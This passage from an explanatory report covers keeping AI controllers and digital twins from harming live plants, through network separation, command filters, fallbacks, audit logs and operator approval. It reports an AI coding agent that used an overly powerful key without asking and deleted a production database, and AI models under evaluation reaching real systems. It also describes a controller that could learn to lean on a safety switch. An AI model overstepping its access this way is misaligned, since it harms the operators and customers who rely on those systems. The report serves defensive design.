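Some firewalls also inspect the content of each message, so they can let a test system read the tank's level but block any message that would write a setpoint. But a firewall has to decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it, so an intruder who takes over the firewall may be able to read or alter everything that passes through.

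These barriers can fail together. A carelessly made copy of the live system has the live address and credentials, so only the missing network route protects the pump. If someone then connects the test computer to the plant's network to download a few readings, that protection disappears too.

#### The PocketOS deletion

A case from ordinary software rather than infrastructure shows how one poorly restricted credential can defeat the separation. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, an AI coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, on April 24, 2026. The agent had been working on a task in staging, a separate environment where developers test changes.

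Techzine reports that the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it without asking. It used a digital key that was meant for a limited function but gave broad permissions at Railway, PocketOS' cloud provider. A single command then deleted the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway's system did not require confirmation. PocketOS' founder, Jer Crane, blamed the lack of confirmation, the shared storage and the overly powerful keys more than the model's decision. A key that worked only in staging would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent decided, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious.

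Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. Such a delay suits a database better than a pump, which may need to stop within seconds, and a backup cannot undo physical damage such as a flooded road.

#### Why the environment has to enforce the separation

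In 2026, AI models under test also reached real systems outside the exercise, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but this did not block their access to real systems. AISI responded with live monitoring, redesigned test environments and tighter controls on internet access.

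An AI model can mistake a simulation for the live plant, or the reverse, and a good digital twin makes this more likely because it closely resembles the plant. Many industrial controllers don't distinguish between the two at all. The tank's controller turns a level, a flow and an electricity price into a pump setting, and it sends the same command whether the numbers come from a sensor or a simulator. Operators therefore have to make sure that a command sent during a test cannot reach the pump, even if the AI is working as intended.

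### Simulated data on live screens

On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, falsely indicated a mass attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that data from a test scenario had accidentally entered the live warning computers.

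The data fed into the operational system for three minutes, and it took NORAD eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way, according to *November 9, 1979*, an Air Force history page. In *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the warning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He was about to call the president when the warning turned out to be false.

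NORAD spent about four months investigating. Its commander reported to the Air Force's chief of staff that tests could not reproduce the exact failure of the message equipment involved, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD then built a $16 million test facility away from its command post, with computers that worked like the live ones. This remedy did not depend on knowing the cause, because no error can send a scenario from unconnected computers to the live screens. GAO concluded that the same type of false alert should not recur.

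Three minutes of false data could be enough to make the tank overflow. The AI controller reads the level every 15 minutes, so a three-minute burst has a one in five chance of coinciding with a reading. If the burst shows 2.0 m when the true level is 5.5 m, the controller may order full power until its next decision. If the town draws no water in that time, the tank overflows, even though the screens show the correct level for most of those 15 minutes.

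#### Test messages that look real

NORAD had more false alerts on June 3 and 6, 1980, because of a different weakness. To check its communication lines, it regularly sent other command posts test messages in the format of a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty component began replacing the zeros with other numbers, so the test messages became warnings of a mass attack.

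NORAD changed the line checks to ordinary communications test messages, which have no field for a missile count. It also added software to compare each outgoing warning with the data behind it, and a screen that showed staff what other command posts were receiving. The new message format is the most useful precedent for a plant, because if a test message differs from a real one only in its values, a single fault can turn one into the other.

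At the tank, each reading could have a field for its origin, such as "measured", "calculated" or "simulated". The live controller should accept a reading only if the field says "measured". If it rejected only readings marked "simulated", it would accept test data that someone had forgotten to label.

A label is also easy to copy by mistake, so the operators could add authentication. If the live PLC and the simulator have different keys, a simulated reading fails the live controller's check even if it is mislabeled as live. This does not protect against tests run inside the live PLC. An engineer may force the level to 2.0 m there to see how the program responds, and the PLC will authenticate the false value like any other. Before returning the PLC to service, someone has to clear all forced values and compare its reading with the real level.

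Archived data must keep its labels too. Suppose the real tank has an area of 450 m², its twin still assumes 500 m², and half of the records used to recalibrate the twin are unlabeled simulations from the twin itself. If the real and simulated records cover the same flows, the software will estimate the area as about 474 m². The twin will then underestimate the rise in level during a two-hour hard fill by 12 cm. Validating the twin on the same mixture would make it look more accurate than it is, because half of the "measurements" came from the twin.

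### A twin as a way into the plant

A twin is attractive to intruders because it collects data that would otherwise be spread across many devices. In *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker who takes over a twin gets all the data about the equipment it represents. If the twin can also send commands, the attacker may be able to operate the equipment while the twin shows operators a false picture. The twin's controls may make this easier, since requesting "fill to 5.8 m" takes less expertise than sending raw signals to a pump motor.

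CISA therefore prefers designs in which the control network pushes data out and the AI has no standing access back in. For the tank, the data could travel like this:

1. The PLC sends each reading to SCADA, which stores it in a historian inside the control network.
2. That historian opens an outward connection and copies new readings to a second historian in a buffer zone between the plant and the office network, often called a demilitarized zone (DMZ).
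3. The twin, in the office or the cloud, logs in to the second historian and reads the data there.

No outside computer can open a connection to the control network. But an ordinary outward connection still carries replies, because the receiver usually confirms that data have arrived. An intruder who controls the second historian could exploit a bug in the first by sending it a malformed reply.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, physically prevents data from returning to the plant. A common design has a light source on the plant's end of an optical fiber and only a light detector on the other end, so nothing can send light back. Changing settings cannot reverse a diode, whereas a mistaken rule change can make a firewall let traffic back in.

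The drawback is that the plant gets no confirmation that its data arrived. If each reading has a serial number, the twin can detect that reading 413 is missing, but it cannot request another copy. The plant can send everything twice to make gaps rarer. Data can also reach the twin late, for example if the historian sends it in batches every five minutes.

The NCSC stresses that a diode controls only the direction of data. An outward diode doesn't stop someone stealing readings from the twin's server or correct false information the twin shows staff. It also protects only the connection where it sits, and the NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside an OT network that may be missing from the network diagram. Voas and colleagues add that even the most secure networks occasionally connect to the outside, such as through a USB drive with a program update.

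One-way gateways are also useful during an attack. The NCSC advises operators to plan and test how they would isolate the plant from outside networks. With a diode, they could cut every other connection and still send readings out, so engineers elsewhere could follow the tank's level. Any setpoints that normally came from outside would stop arriving, and a local fallback such as the float switch would have to take over.

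### How much separation can a useful twin keep?

Completely isolating the tank's twin would protect it from intruders, but it would also make the twin useless for running the tank. Without new readings, its estimate of the level would soon become inaccurate, and if its results had no effect on decisions, it would not meet the National Academies' definition of a digital twin. Any separation that remains depends on how the twin's results reach the pump.

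| | Read-only twin | Twin whose advice a person enters | Twin that writes setpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Forecasts when the pump will need repair | Proposes 0.25 m³/s, and an operator types it into SCADA | Sends 0.25 m³/s to SCADA |
| Path from plant to twin | One-way gateway | One-way gateway | One-way gateway or two-way connection |
| Path from twin to pump | None, apart from staff who later act on a report | The operator | A network connection |
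| What an intruder in the twin could do | Steal data and mislead the people who plan repairs | Also propose harmful settings | Also send any setpoint that the plant's checks accept |
| Remaining separation | No route for commands | No route for commands, and a person who may notice a bad one | Limits on what the connection can carry |

CISA gives the example of a read-only system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. A wrong forecast could still lead to an unnecessary repair or a missed one, but staff have days to question it.

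Manual entry preserves the one-way gateway but is slow. Operators could type the 96 settings a day that the tank needs, and operators at ENEOS typed in settings for six months. Nobody could type the 10,000 commands a second that the TCV tokamak's controller sends to its coils. Typing also blocks malware, since an operator who enters "0.25" cannot transfer a virus with it. But the operator can still enter a harmful number, especially if only the twin's own screen would show that it is harmful.

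A digital twin that writes setpoints needs a route into the control network, but the NCSC advises that monitoring and analytics systems should have no direct control over operational technology (OT). It also warns against using two data diodes pointing in opposite directions, with software on the plant's side to process incoming data. Together the diodes form a two-way connection, and malicious data may exploit a bug in the software before the software can reject it. The NCSC would count this connection as a properly controlled crossing only if, at a minimum, hardware checked the structure of incoming data before it reached the software.

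The tank's operators could simplify that check by permitting only a single number in a fixed format, so that hardware can discard everything else. An intruder could then send a bad pump setting but could not reprogram the PLC. The operators should also give the twin its own account, with permission to change only this setpoint. CISA recommends logging the AI under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell who or what gave an order.

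In another design, the operators would install a fixed copy of the AI controller inside the control network instead of sending in its commands from outside. The copy would read the level and set the pump. The full twin would stay outside, receive data through a one-way gateway, and help engineers train and test better versions of the controller. It would influence the pump only when the operators installed a new version, perhaps a few times a year. This seems the best arrangement for operators who want closed-loop control without a permanent connection to the twin.

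It has two drawbacks. The inner controller cannot use the twin's latest corrections, so a newly discovered error in the floor area affects every fill until the next update. Operators who want to simulate each command before the pump receives it also need a second, smaller twin inside the control network.

### Moving a tested model into the plant

Each new version of the controller has to cross the boundary that the operators have worked to close. It is also much harder to inspect than a setpoint, because a neural network may consist of millions of numbers that look equally meaningless whether or not someone has tampered with them. A controlled procedure for the tank might look like this:

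1. **Freeze the version.** Engineers stop changing the controller and record its training data, the twin it was trained in and its test results.
2. **Compute a hash.** A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code.
3. **Get approval.** Someone who did not build the controller reviews the test results and approves that exact hash.
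4. **Transfer the file.** It waits in the buffer zone, where staff scan it. An operator then opens a temporary connection from inside the plant, fetches the file and closes the connection.
5. **Check the hash again.** The operator recalculates it inside the plant and compares it with the approved one, which arrived by another route, such as on paper.
6. **Add the live settings.** Plant staff enter the real PLC's address and credentials, which the developers never had.
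7. **Start without authority.** The controller runs in shadow mode before it can move the pump, and the old version stays ready to take over.

Voas and colleagues suggest using hashes in a similar way to detect counterfeit twins. An attacker could also alter a web page that lists the correct hashes, so they propose an unalterable public record or identical copies in separate places, such as offline backups. The tank's old controller needs the same protection. If the account that installs new versions can also delete the old ones, a single mistake could remove both, as happened to PocketOS' database and backups.

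A matching hash proves only that the plant received the file that the reviewer approved. It doesn't show that the controller is safe, and it can't reveal tampering before approval, such as false readings in the training data. The live settings are also a weak point, because nobody can fully test them outside the plant. It helps to keep them in a short separate file that two people can read line by line.

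Data also have to move from the live system to the simulation, since engineers want to test with real records. CISA advises against exposing production data in test environments, which often have weaker protection. An intruder could learn from a year of the tank's readings when the level is usually highest and how quickly operators respond. The engineers could remove names, locations and network addresses from the records, or use simulated data for early tests and restrict access to the real records.

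Products with built-in AI can bypass this procedure. Some OT devices now need an internet connection for their AI features, and a vendor that can update such a device remotely can change a controller that the operators have already tested. CISA suggests asking vendors whether a product can run on site without constant internet access, and specifying in the contract when the operator may switch off its AI features. The tank's operators should also ask whether they can refuse an update until they have tested it.

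## What limits the commands an AI controller may send?

A controller can pass its tests, be installed unaltered and still send a dangerous command in a situation that nobody tested. Operators therefore place limits between the controller and the equipment. These limits apply to every command, whether it comes from a well-trained controller, a faulty one or an intruder using the controller's account. The table shows how five layers might protect the tank.

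| Layer | Rule at the tank | What the rule relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The AI's account can change the inflow setpoint and nothing else | Correct access settings |
| Bounds | The setpoint must lie between 0 and 0.30 m³/s and may rise by at most 0.10 m³/s at a time | Correct units and limits |
| Interlock | The pump cannot run while its inlet valve is closed | The valve's position sensor |
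| Runtime assurance | No full pumping above a level reading of 5.30 m | The level sensor, the floor area, the town's minimum demand and the pump's stopping time |
| Safety instrumented system | A separate switch stops the pump at 5.75 m | Its own sensor, wiring and power cutoff |

Training the AI never to give a dangerous order is not an adequate alternative. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a total score and does not guarantee that a controller will respect any particular limit, during training or afterward. Methods that do address limits mostly offer statistical safety, meaning the limits are met on average, but process plants typically need hard safety, meaning the limits are met at every step. Suppose the tank's controller earns $20 a day in its score by pumping aggressively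 and loses $500 for each overflow. If it floods the road once in a 30-day month, its score still rises by $100.

### Permission, bounds and interlocks

The simplest limits restrict what a command can contain. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a power grid design in which a language-model agent has no credentials for the equipment and can only propose one of four actions: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the demand at one location, or do nothing. Software rejects any proposal that names a nonexistent line or contains a number outside the permitted range.

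These checks are fast and easy to inspect, but a correctly formatted command can still be dangerous. Rafy simulated attacks on a 14-bus test grid, with a random proposal generator in place of a real language model. Of 500 proposals, 421 were unsafe, for example because they would have overloaded a line. All 421 were correctly formatted, so a format check alone let them through.

Tighter bounds can remove more of the danger. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), an AI controller for chemical processes adjusts the parameters of an operating recipe and of PID controllers that experts designed, rather than setting valves directly. It must stay within a range that the experts consider safe. Even early in training, the controller performs acceptably because the recipe already works. But it cannot discover a better procedure if the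 recipe doesn't allow for it.

Limits on the rate of change protect equipment from sudden shocks, but a badly chosen limit can cause an accident. Suppose the tank's setpoint could rise or fall by only 0.05 m³/s every 15 minutes. If the pump were at full power and the town were drawing 0.05 m³/s, the level would rise another 0.90 m after the AI began to cut the flow. The rule in the table therefore limits only increases.

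An interlock blocks a command until some other condition holds. The pump's interlock checks that the inlet valve is open, because running with it closed could damage the pump. Interlocks are much older than AI and often run in the PLC, where a careless program change can disable them, as happened at Taum Sauk when AmerenUE left letters out of a program change.

An order for 0.30 m³/s can satisfy all of these rules even when the tank is nearly full. Catching it requires a check that uses the tank's level.

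### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture is a widely used design for such a check. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. It has three parts:

- **A complex controller** performs well but comes with no guarantee. At the tank, this is the AI.
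- **A simple controller** performs less well, but engineers can show that it keeps the plant safe. The tank could use the float switch that holds the level between 3 and 4 m.
- **A monitor** decides which of the two controls the pump.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose the tank is at 5.50 m and the AI's order would raise it by 0.45 m in 15 minutes, to 5.95 m, which is still below the rim. A large pump may have to slow down gradually to avoid a pressure surge in its pipe. If water keeps flowing in for five more minutes, the tank overflows even though the float switch has ordered the pump to stop. The monitor therefore has to check both that the order itself wouldn't cause an overflow and that the simple controller could still prevent one afterwards.

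This gives a guarantee that does not depend on the AI. If the tank starts in a recoverable state and the monitor allows only commands that keep it in one, the simple controller can always take over in time. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, which can be small programs. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes later versions for neural networks and for groups of agents, each with its own monitor.

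The guarantee still requires a sound model of the plant, a known limit on sensor error and a switch that works in time. It can also make the system cautious. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the complex controller can work only where engineers have certified that the simple one can recover. Their design for mobile robots enlarges that region by switching among several simple controllers as conditions change. In their tests, the robots stayed safe when the team deliberately introduced faults.

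### How full is too full?

For the tank, the monitor's rule comes from the level equation. Suppose the town never draws less than 0.05 m³/s, so the net inflow at full power is at most 0.25 m³/s. The order lasts 15 minutes and the pump takes five more to run down. To be safe, the monitor counts all 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, at full flow:

0.25 × 1,200 / 500 = 0.60 m

If the sensor may read up to 0.10 m too low, the highest reading at which the monitor can allow full pumping is

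6.00 − 0.60 − 0.10 = 5.30 m

The 0.10 m has to cover offset and drift as well as the sensor's ordinary scatter. Different assumptions give different limits.

| Assumption | Largest rise | Largest sensor error | Highest safe reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.60 m | 0.10 m | 5.30 m |
| The sensor may read 0.30 m too low | 0.60 m | 0.30 m | 5.10 m |
| The floor area is really 450 m² | 0.67 m | 0.10 m | 5.23 m |
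| The town may stop drawing water | 0.72 m | 0.10 m | 5.18 m |
| All three changes together | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 4.90 m |

If the monitor uses 5.30 m but the floor area is 450 m², that one wrong number could let it permit an order that takes the water to 6.07 m, even though the monitor is working as designed.

Under the most pessimistic assumptions, the AI cannot use full pumping in the top 1.10 m of the tank, which may mean buying more electricity at expensive times. Better evidence recovers some of that space. For example, reducing the possible sensor error from 0.30 m to 0.10 m makes another 100 m³ available for full pumping.

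### Adjusting a command instead of refusing it

A Simplex monitor either accepts the AI's control or replaces it. A safety filter instead looks for the nearest safe command:

minimize (*u*′ − *u*)², subject to the predicted state staying within its limits

Here *u* is the command the AI proposed and *u*′ is the one the filter sends. If *u* is already safe, the filter sends it unchanged.

*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) applies this idea to voltage limits on a local power grid. The filter predicts the voltage at every bus with a model trained on measurements, so it needs no map of the grid, but its protection is only as reliable as that model. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) describes a filter for drug manufacturing that looks several steps ahead. It passes a command unchanged if the process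 can meet every limit over that period. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that the filter's changes will not make the process unstable.

Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which measures how much safety margin remains in state *x*. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. In a system that takes one decision at a time, a common rule is

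*h*(*x*ₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) × *h*(*x*ₜ)

where η is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. In plain words, one command may use up at most a fraction η of the remaining margin. The margin can shrink at every step, but it never falls below zero.

For the tank, subtracting 0.10 m for sensor error and 0.15 m for the pump's run-down from the 6.0 m rim leaves a ceiling of 5.75 m, so

*h* = 5.75 − level reading

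With η = 1, a command may use the whole margin, and the filter allows full pumping up to 5.30 m, the same limit as before. With η = 0.5, a command may use only half the margin. At a reading of 5.15 m, the margin is 0.60 m, so the level may rise by at most 0.30 m in the next 15 minutes. If the AI asks for 0.30 m³/s and the town is drawing 0.05 m³/s, the filter reduces the flow to about 0.22 m³/s. At the next two decisions it would allow about 0.13 and then 0.09 m³/s. The level rises more slowly as it nears the ceiling, but the AI can no longer pump at full power above 4.85 m.

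### What barrier functions leave out

The inequality contains a prediction, *h*(*x*ₜ₊₁), and a measurement, *h*(*x*ₜ). Both have to be accurate, or the filter has to allow for their errors.

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for plants that engineers understand only partly. The filter starts from a simplified model, learns the missing behavior from data and puts an uncertainty band around the learned behavior. A command must be safe for every behavior within the band. The guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the band contains the real behavior with high probability and that the error in the estimated state has a known limit.

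The first of those assumptions can fail badly. In one of the team's simulated tests with a common type of model, bands that should have contained 95% of the true values contained only about 34%. The researchers describe a correction that widens the bands after a check against separate data. If no command meets the safety condition, the software still returns a command, with a heavy penalty in its calculation. The guarantee does not cover that command, so operators would want an alarm and a fallback for such cases.

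A filter also protects only the limits that its designers wrote into it. The tank's filter, for example, would let the AI run the tank dry unless it had a second barrier for low water. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a filter prevented every violation of its protected limits on six simulated robot control tasks, but the robots still broke limits on speed, angle and rate that the filter did not cover. Controllers trained with penalties for all the limits stayed within those limits, so training and filtering are worth combining.

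*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) shows a similar trade-off between goals. In a month-long simulation, a filter made a learned heating controller comply with every grid request to adjust its electricity use, and performance stayed close to that of the unfiltered controller. However, complying in extreme weather could leave rooms outside their comfort range more often.

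Even a filter that keeps the plant safe can make it behave badly. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can make a stable system cycle endlessly or settle in the wrong place. For example, a robot might stop behind an obstacle because the filter holds it back whenever its controller pushes it forward. Engineers therefore need to test the AI and the filter as one system.

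### A level sensor stuck at 5.2 m

Suppose the level sensor sticks at 5.2 m while the water is at 5.8 m. The AI orders full pumping, and the monitor approves the command because 5.2 m is below its limit of 5.30 m. With a net inflow of 0.25 m³/s, the water reaches the rim in 400 seconds.

The same order also passes the barrier function check with η = 1. Both calculations are correct, but they allow for a sensor error of 0.10 m and the real error is 0.60 m. A more sophisticated filter using the same reading would have the same problem.

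A safety instrumented system can stop the overflow because it does not use that reading. With the high-level switch at 5.75 m, the water would already cover it and the pump could not start. If the pump had been running when the water reached the switch, the five-minute run-down would have raised the level another 0.15 m, to a peak of 5.90 m.

The switch needs its own probe, a relay outside the PLC and a direct means of cutting power to the pump. If it only sent a signal to the PLC, one PLC fault could disable both the normal control and the backup. The AI should not be able to change the trip level or bypass the switch. CISA lists bypassing safety processes among the risks of using AI in OT, and says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there.

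The monitor's limit also needs to be far enough below the level that trips the switch. If the AI starts pumping at full power at 5.30 m, the level may peak at 5.90 m and trip the switch, although nothing has gone wrong. To keep the switch for emergencies, the operators would have to lower the monitor's limit from 5.30 m to 5.05 m. The monitor would then block full pumping at a reading of 5.2 m, but would still allow it if the sensor were stuck at 5.0 m.

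That space matters because the switch sometimes fails. Suppose it fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the other layers let a dangerous order through once every ten years, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years, assuming the failures are independent. But if the AI relies on the switch to end a hard fill every night, the tank overflows three or four times a year. A learned controller that is rewarded for fuller tanks could come to rely on the switch in this way.

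### Simulating each command before release

A fixed limit of 5.30 m has to allow for the lowest demand the operators expect. A digital twin can use the current demand, so it can permit some pumping that the fixed limit would block. If the town is drawing 0.15 m³/s, the twin predicts that 20 minutes of full pumping will raise the level by 0.36 m, which would be safe when the reading starts at 5.45 m.

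*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes this kind of check for large data centers, where AI agents would move computing jobs and adjust power, cooling and network routes. The twin simulates each proposed action and issues a "validation certificate" if the result is acceptable. The equipment accepts only actions with a certificate, which expires if conditions change before the action takes place. At the tank, the certificate would have to expire if demand fell from 0.15 to 0.05 m³/s, because the same command could then raise the water to 6.15 m, allowing for sensor error.

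A companion paper, *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026), describes planning software that rules out a rejected plan and tries again. If time runs out, the data center keeps its current arrangement and alerts an operator. For the largest problems Cruzes tested, finding a plan usually took about 0.1 seconds, but the slowest search took 60 seconds of a five-minute cycle. Five searches that slow would use up the whole cycle, leaving no time for the twin's simulations. Both papers propose designs and do not report trials in a working data center.

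The guard in Rafy's grid study simulates each proposed command on a model of the grid and releases it only if no line or generator would exceed its limit, no part of the grid would become isolated, and cuts to customers' supply would stay within a set maximum. It released none of the 421 unsafe commands, while a text filter that searched for signs of an attack released 210. The guard completed 95% of its checks in less than half a millisecond.

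The perfect score shows only that the program worked as written, because Rafy used the same grid model as the guard to decide which commands were unsafe. In a more informative test, the guard's model differed from the simulated grid. The table shows the share of unsafe commands the guard accepted in that test.

| Error in the guard's model | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand at each bus is off by up to this much, in either direction | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
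| Every line's real limit is lower than the model's by this much | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand partly cancel out across the grid, but every overstated line limit makes the guard more likely to approve a command. The wrong floor area in the tank's twin has the same effect. Rafy suggests safety margins, which would block more unsafe commands but also refuse some safe ones. The study covers only single commands and leaves out voltage limits and failures that spread.

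As with reviews in shadow mode, a digital twin may approve bad commands that the AI learned while training in that twin. A cruder but independent check, such as the level equation with a floor area of 450 m² and no outflow, could be more useful.

### Does rejecting bad commands keep a grid safe?

Malik (2026) tested a similar check over longer periods in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. On a simulated 14-bus grid, a "shield" simulated each command one step ahead. If the command would overload a line, the shield rejected it and took no action instead. Malik forced a line out of service in each of 20 runs of up to 200 steps. In the table, 100% is the most that a line can safely carry.

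| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Commands rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | None |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield made runs last about three times as long, but lines still went over their limit, likely because doing nothing after an outage can also be dangerous. Rejecting a command helps only if a safe alternative exists. The best results came from a controller that chose among broader actions and seldom proposed anything the shield had to reject.

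On a larger grid of 118 buses, every version survived all 200 steps, but the shield seemed to raise peak loading. It averaged 88% for the learned controller alone and 91% for the version with only a shield, which rejected 18.8 commands per run. But Malik describes that version in one place as the learned controller with a shield and in another as random commands with a shield. If the commands were random, they could explain the higher loading. Malik also reports no range of results across runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

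### When the data or the AI fail

Every layer that can block a command needs a substitute for it. CISA recommends failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control at preset thresholds. Plants should also update their existing safety procedures to cover how the AI could fail and how to bypass or replace it.

The fallback can be fairly capable. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes earlier work in which a supervisor accepts a learned controller's action only if it meets conditions for stability and safety. Otherwise, the supervisor uses either a conventional controller that also optimizes costs or a simpler one that only stabilizes the process.

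A fallback should not depend on whatever has failed. The tank's float switch has its own float, so it still works when the level sensor sticks. A conventional PID controller that used the stuck sensor could overfill the tank just as the AI did.

The AI may also stop sending commands. If its server crashes just after the AI commands full power with the tank at 4.00 m, and the PLC holds the last setpoint, the tank overflows 67 minutes later. Each setpoint should therefore expire unless the AI renews it. The table lists possible responses to this and other failures.

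| Failure | Response at the tank |
|---|---|
| The level reading is five minutes old | Add 0.18 m to it, the most the level could have risen |
| The level reading is missing or flagged as bad | The float switch takes over |
| The AI sends no new setpoint for 20 minutes | The setpoint expires and the float switch takes over |
| The twin that checks commands is unavailable | The AI may only reduce the flow, and only while the level is above 3 m |
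| The monitor itself stops | The float switch takes over |

Cruzes suggests similar rules for data centers. If a slowly changing value such as outdoor temperature is out of date, the software can use a forecast with a wider margin of error. For a value that matters to safety, it should assume a pessimistic figure. If no safe substitute exists, it should wait for new data before changing anything. When the twin is unavailable, the agents may take only actions that the operator has already judged low-risk.

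What counts as safe depends on the plant. Stopping the pump prevents a flood, but if it stays off, the town runs out of water. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) accounts for both dangers by measuring risk partly as the distance above or below a normal water level. It compares the learned controller's risk with a traditional controller's risk plus an adjustable allowance. This relative standard is useful if the traditional controller has a good record, but that controller may have weaknesses of its own.

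The system also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the monitor transferred control to the float switch above 5.30 m and back to the AI as soon as the level fell to 5.29 m, the pump might start and stop repeatedly. The operators could require the level to fall to 4 m before the AI regains control, and require an engineer to find the cause if the monitor had overridden the AI several times that week.

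### Recording who ordered what

For each decision, the tank's log should record the readings the AI received, the setpoint it proposed, the setpoint the filter released and the reason for any difference. The log should also include the AI's separate identity, which CISA advises recording, and the versions of the AI, the filter and the twin. Cruzes proposes signing each record so that it ties an action to the conditions under which the twin approved it.

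Someone could still alter the log later. Rafy's design makes this easier to detect by linking each record to the one before:

*h*ₜ = H(*h*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the new record, H is a hash function, and *h*ₜ is the resulting code (unrelated to the barrier function). Changing an old record changes every later code, so the log no longer matches a code that the operators have stored elsewhere. In Rafy's test, changing one past decision made the check fail. The method cannot detect a record that was false when the software wrote it, such as a level of 5.2 m from the stuck sensor.

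The log also shows how often the filter reduces the AI's orders. Suppose it reduces 30 of the 96 orders the AI gives each day. The tank stays safe and the released setpoints look sensible, but almost a third of the AI's orders are unsafe and the town is relying on the filter to correct them. Nobody could tell this from a log that contained only the released setpoints.

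## When can a human operator catch a wrong command?

If automatic limits let a bad command through, the last check may be a person who has to approve it. Approval adds safety only under four conditions.

| Condition | Met at the tank | Not met at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | An operator reviews tonight's pumping plan in the afternoon | The water reaches the rim before anyone looks at the screen |
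| Independent information | A radar sensor shows 5.8 m while the AI's pressure sensor shows 5.2 m | Every number on the screen comes from the pressure sensor |
| Skill to judge | The operator often runs the pump by hand and knows how fast the tank fills | The operator has not run the pump by hand for a year |
| Authority to refuse | The operator can reject a command and hand the pump to the float switch | A manager has to agree first |

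### How much time is there?

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that the roughly 140 US transmission control centers process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, and that their operators make decisions minute by minute. Some dangerous events are over before a person can read the first alarm, while others take days.

| Event | Time available | Who or what can act |
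|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a transmission line | A fraction of a second | Automatic protection |
| Western grid, 1996, from the first generator shutdown at McNary to the loss of the lines to California | 75 seconds | Automatic protection |
| Tank at 5.50 m with the pump at full power and no water leaving | 14 minutes | The high-level switch, or an operator who is already watching |
| Ohio, 2003, from the first major line failure until cutting off customers was the only remedy | About 40 minutes | Operators, if their alarms work |
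| Level sensor that drifts by 1 mm an hour | Days | A person with a measuring tape |

If the tank's level sensor is stuck, the operator doesn't get the full 14 minutes to act. The physics check takes about two and a half minutes to raise an alarm, and the pump may take five more to run down. That leaves a little over six minutes to notice the alarm, work out what it means and stop the pump. In 1979, NORAD's staff needed eight minutes to be confident that a missile warning was false. In Ohio, 20 minutes passed before anyone telephoned to check the status of a line. Investigators wrote about those cases because they went badly, so typical responses are probably faster, but a safety design has to allow for slow ones too.

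Approval happens before the command takes effect, so it also matters how long the plant can wait for the operator's answer. The tank can usually keep its old setpoint for another five minutes without harm, but a tokamak needs its commands too quickly for a person to approve them. The allowable wait can also vary between commands at the same plant. An order to start pumping can wait for approval, but an order to stop pumping when the tank is nearly full should take effect without it.

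### Control-room experiments

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of operator support on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25. One group had a basic alarm list and paper procedures. A second also had alarm prioritization, which filters out less important alarms. A third had prioritized alarms and on-screen procedures. A fourth had both of these plus an AI that detected faults, explained their likely consequences and listed recovery steps.

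Everyone handled three faults. The table compares the group that had the AI with the group that had everything else.

| Fault | Difficulty | Effect of adding the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails | Low | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Medium | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings |
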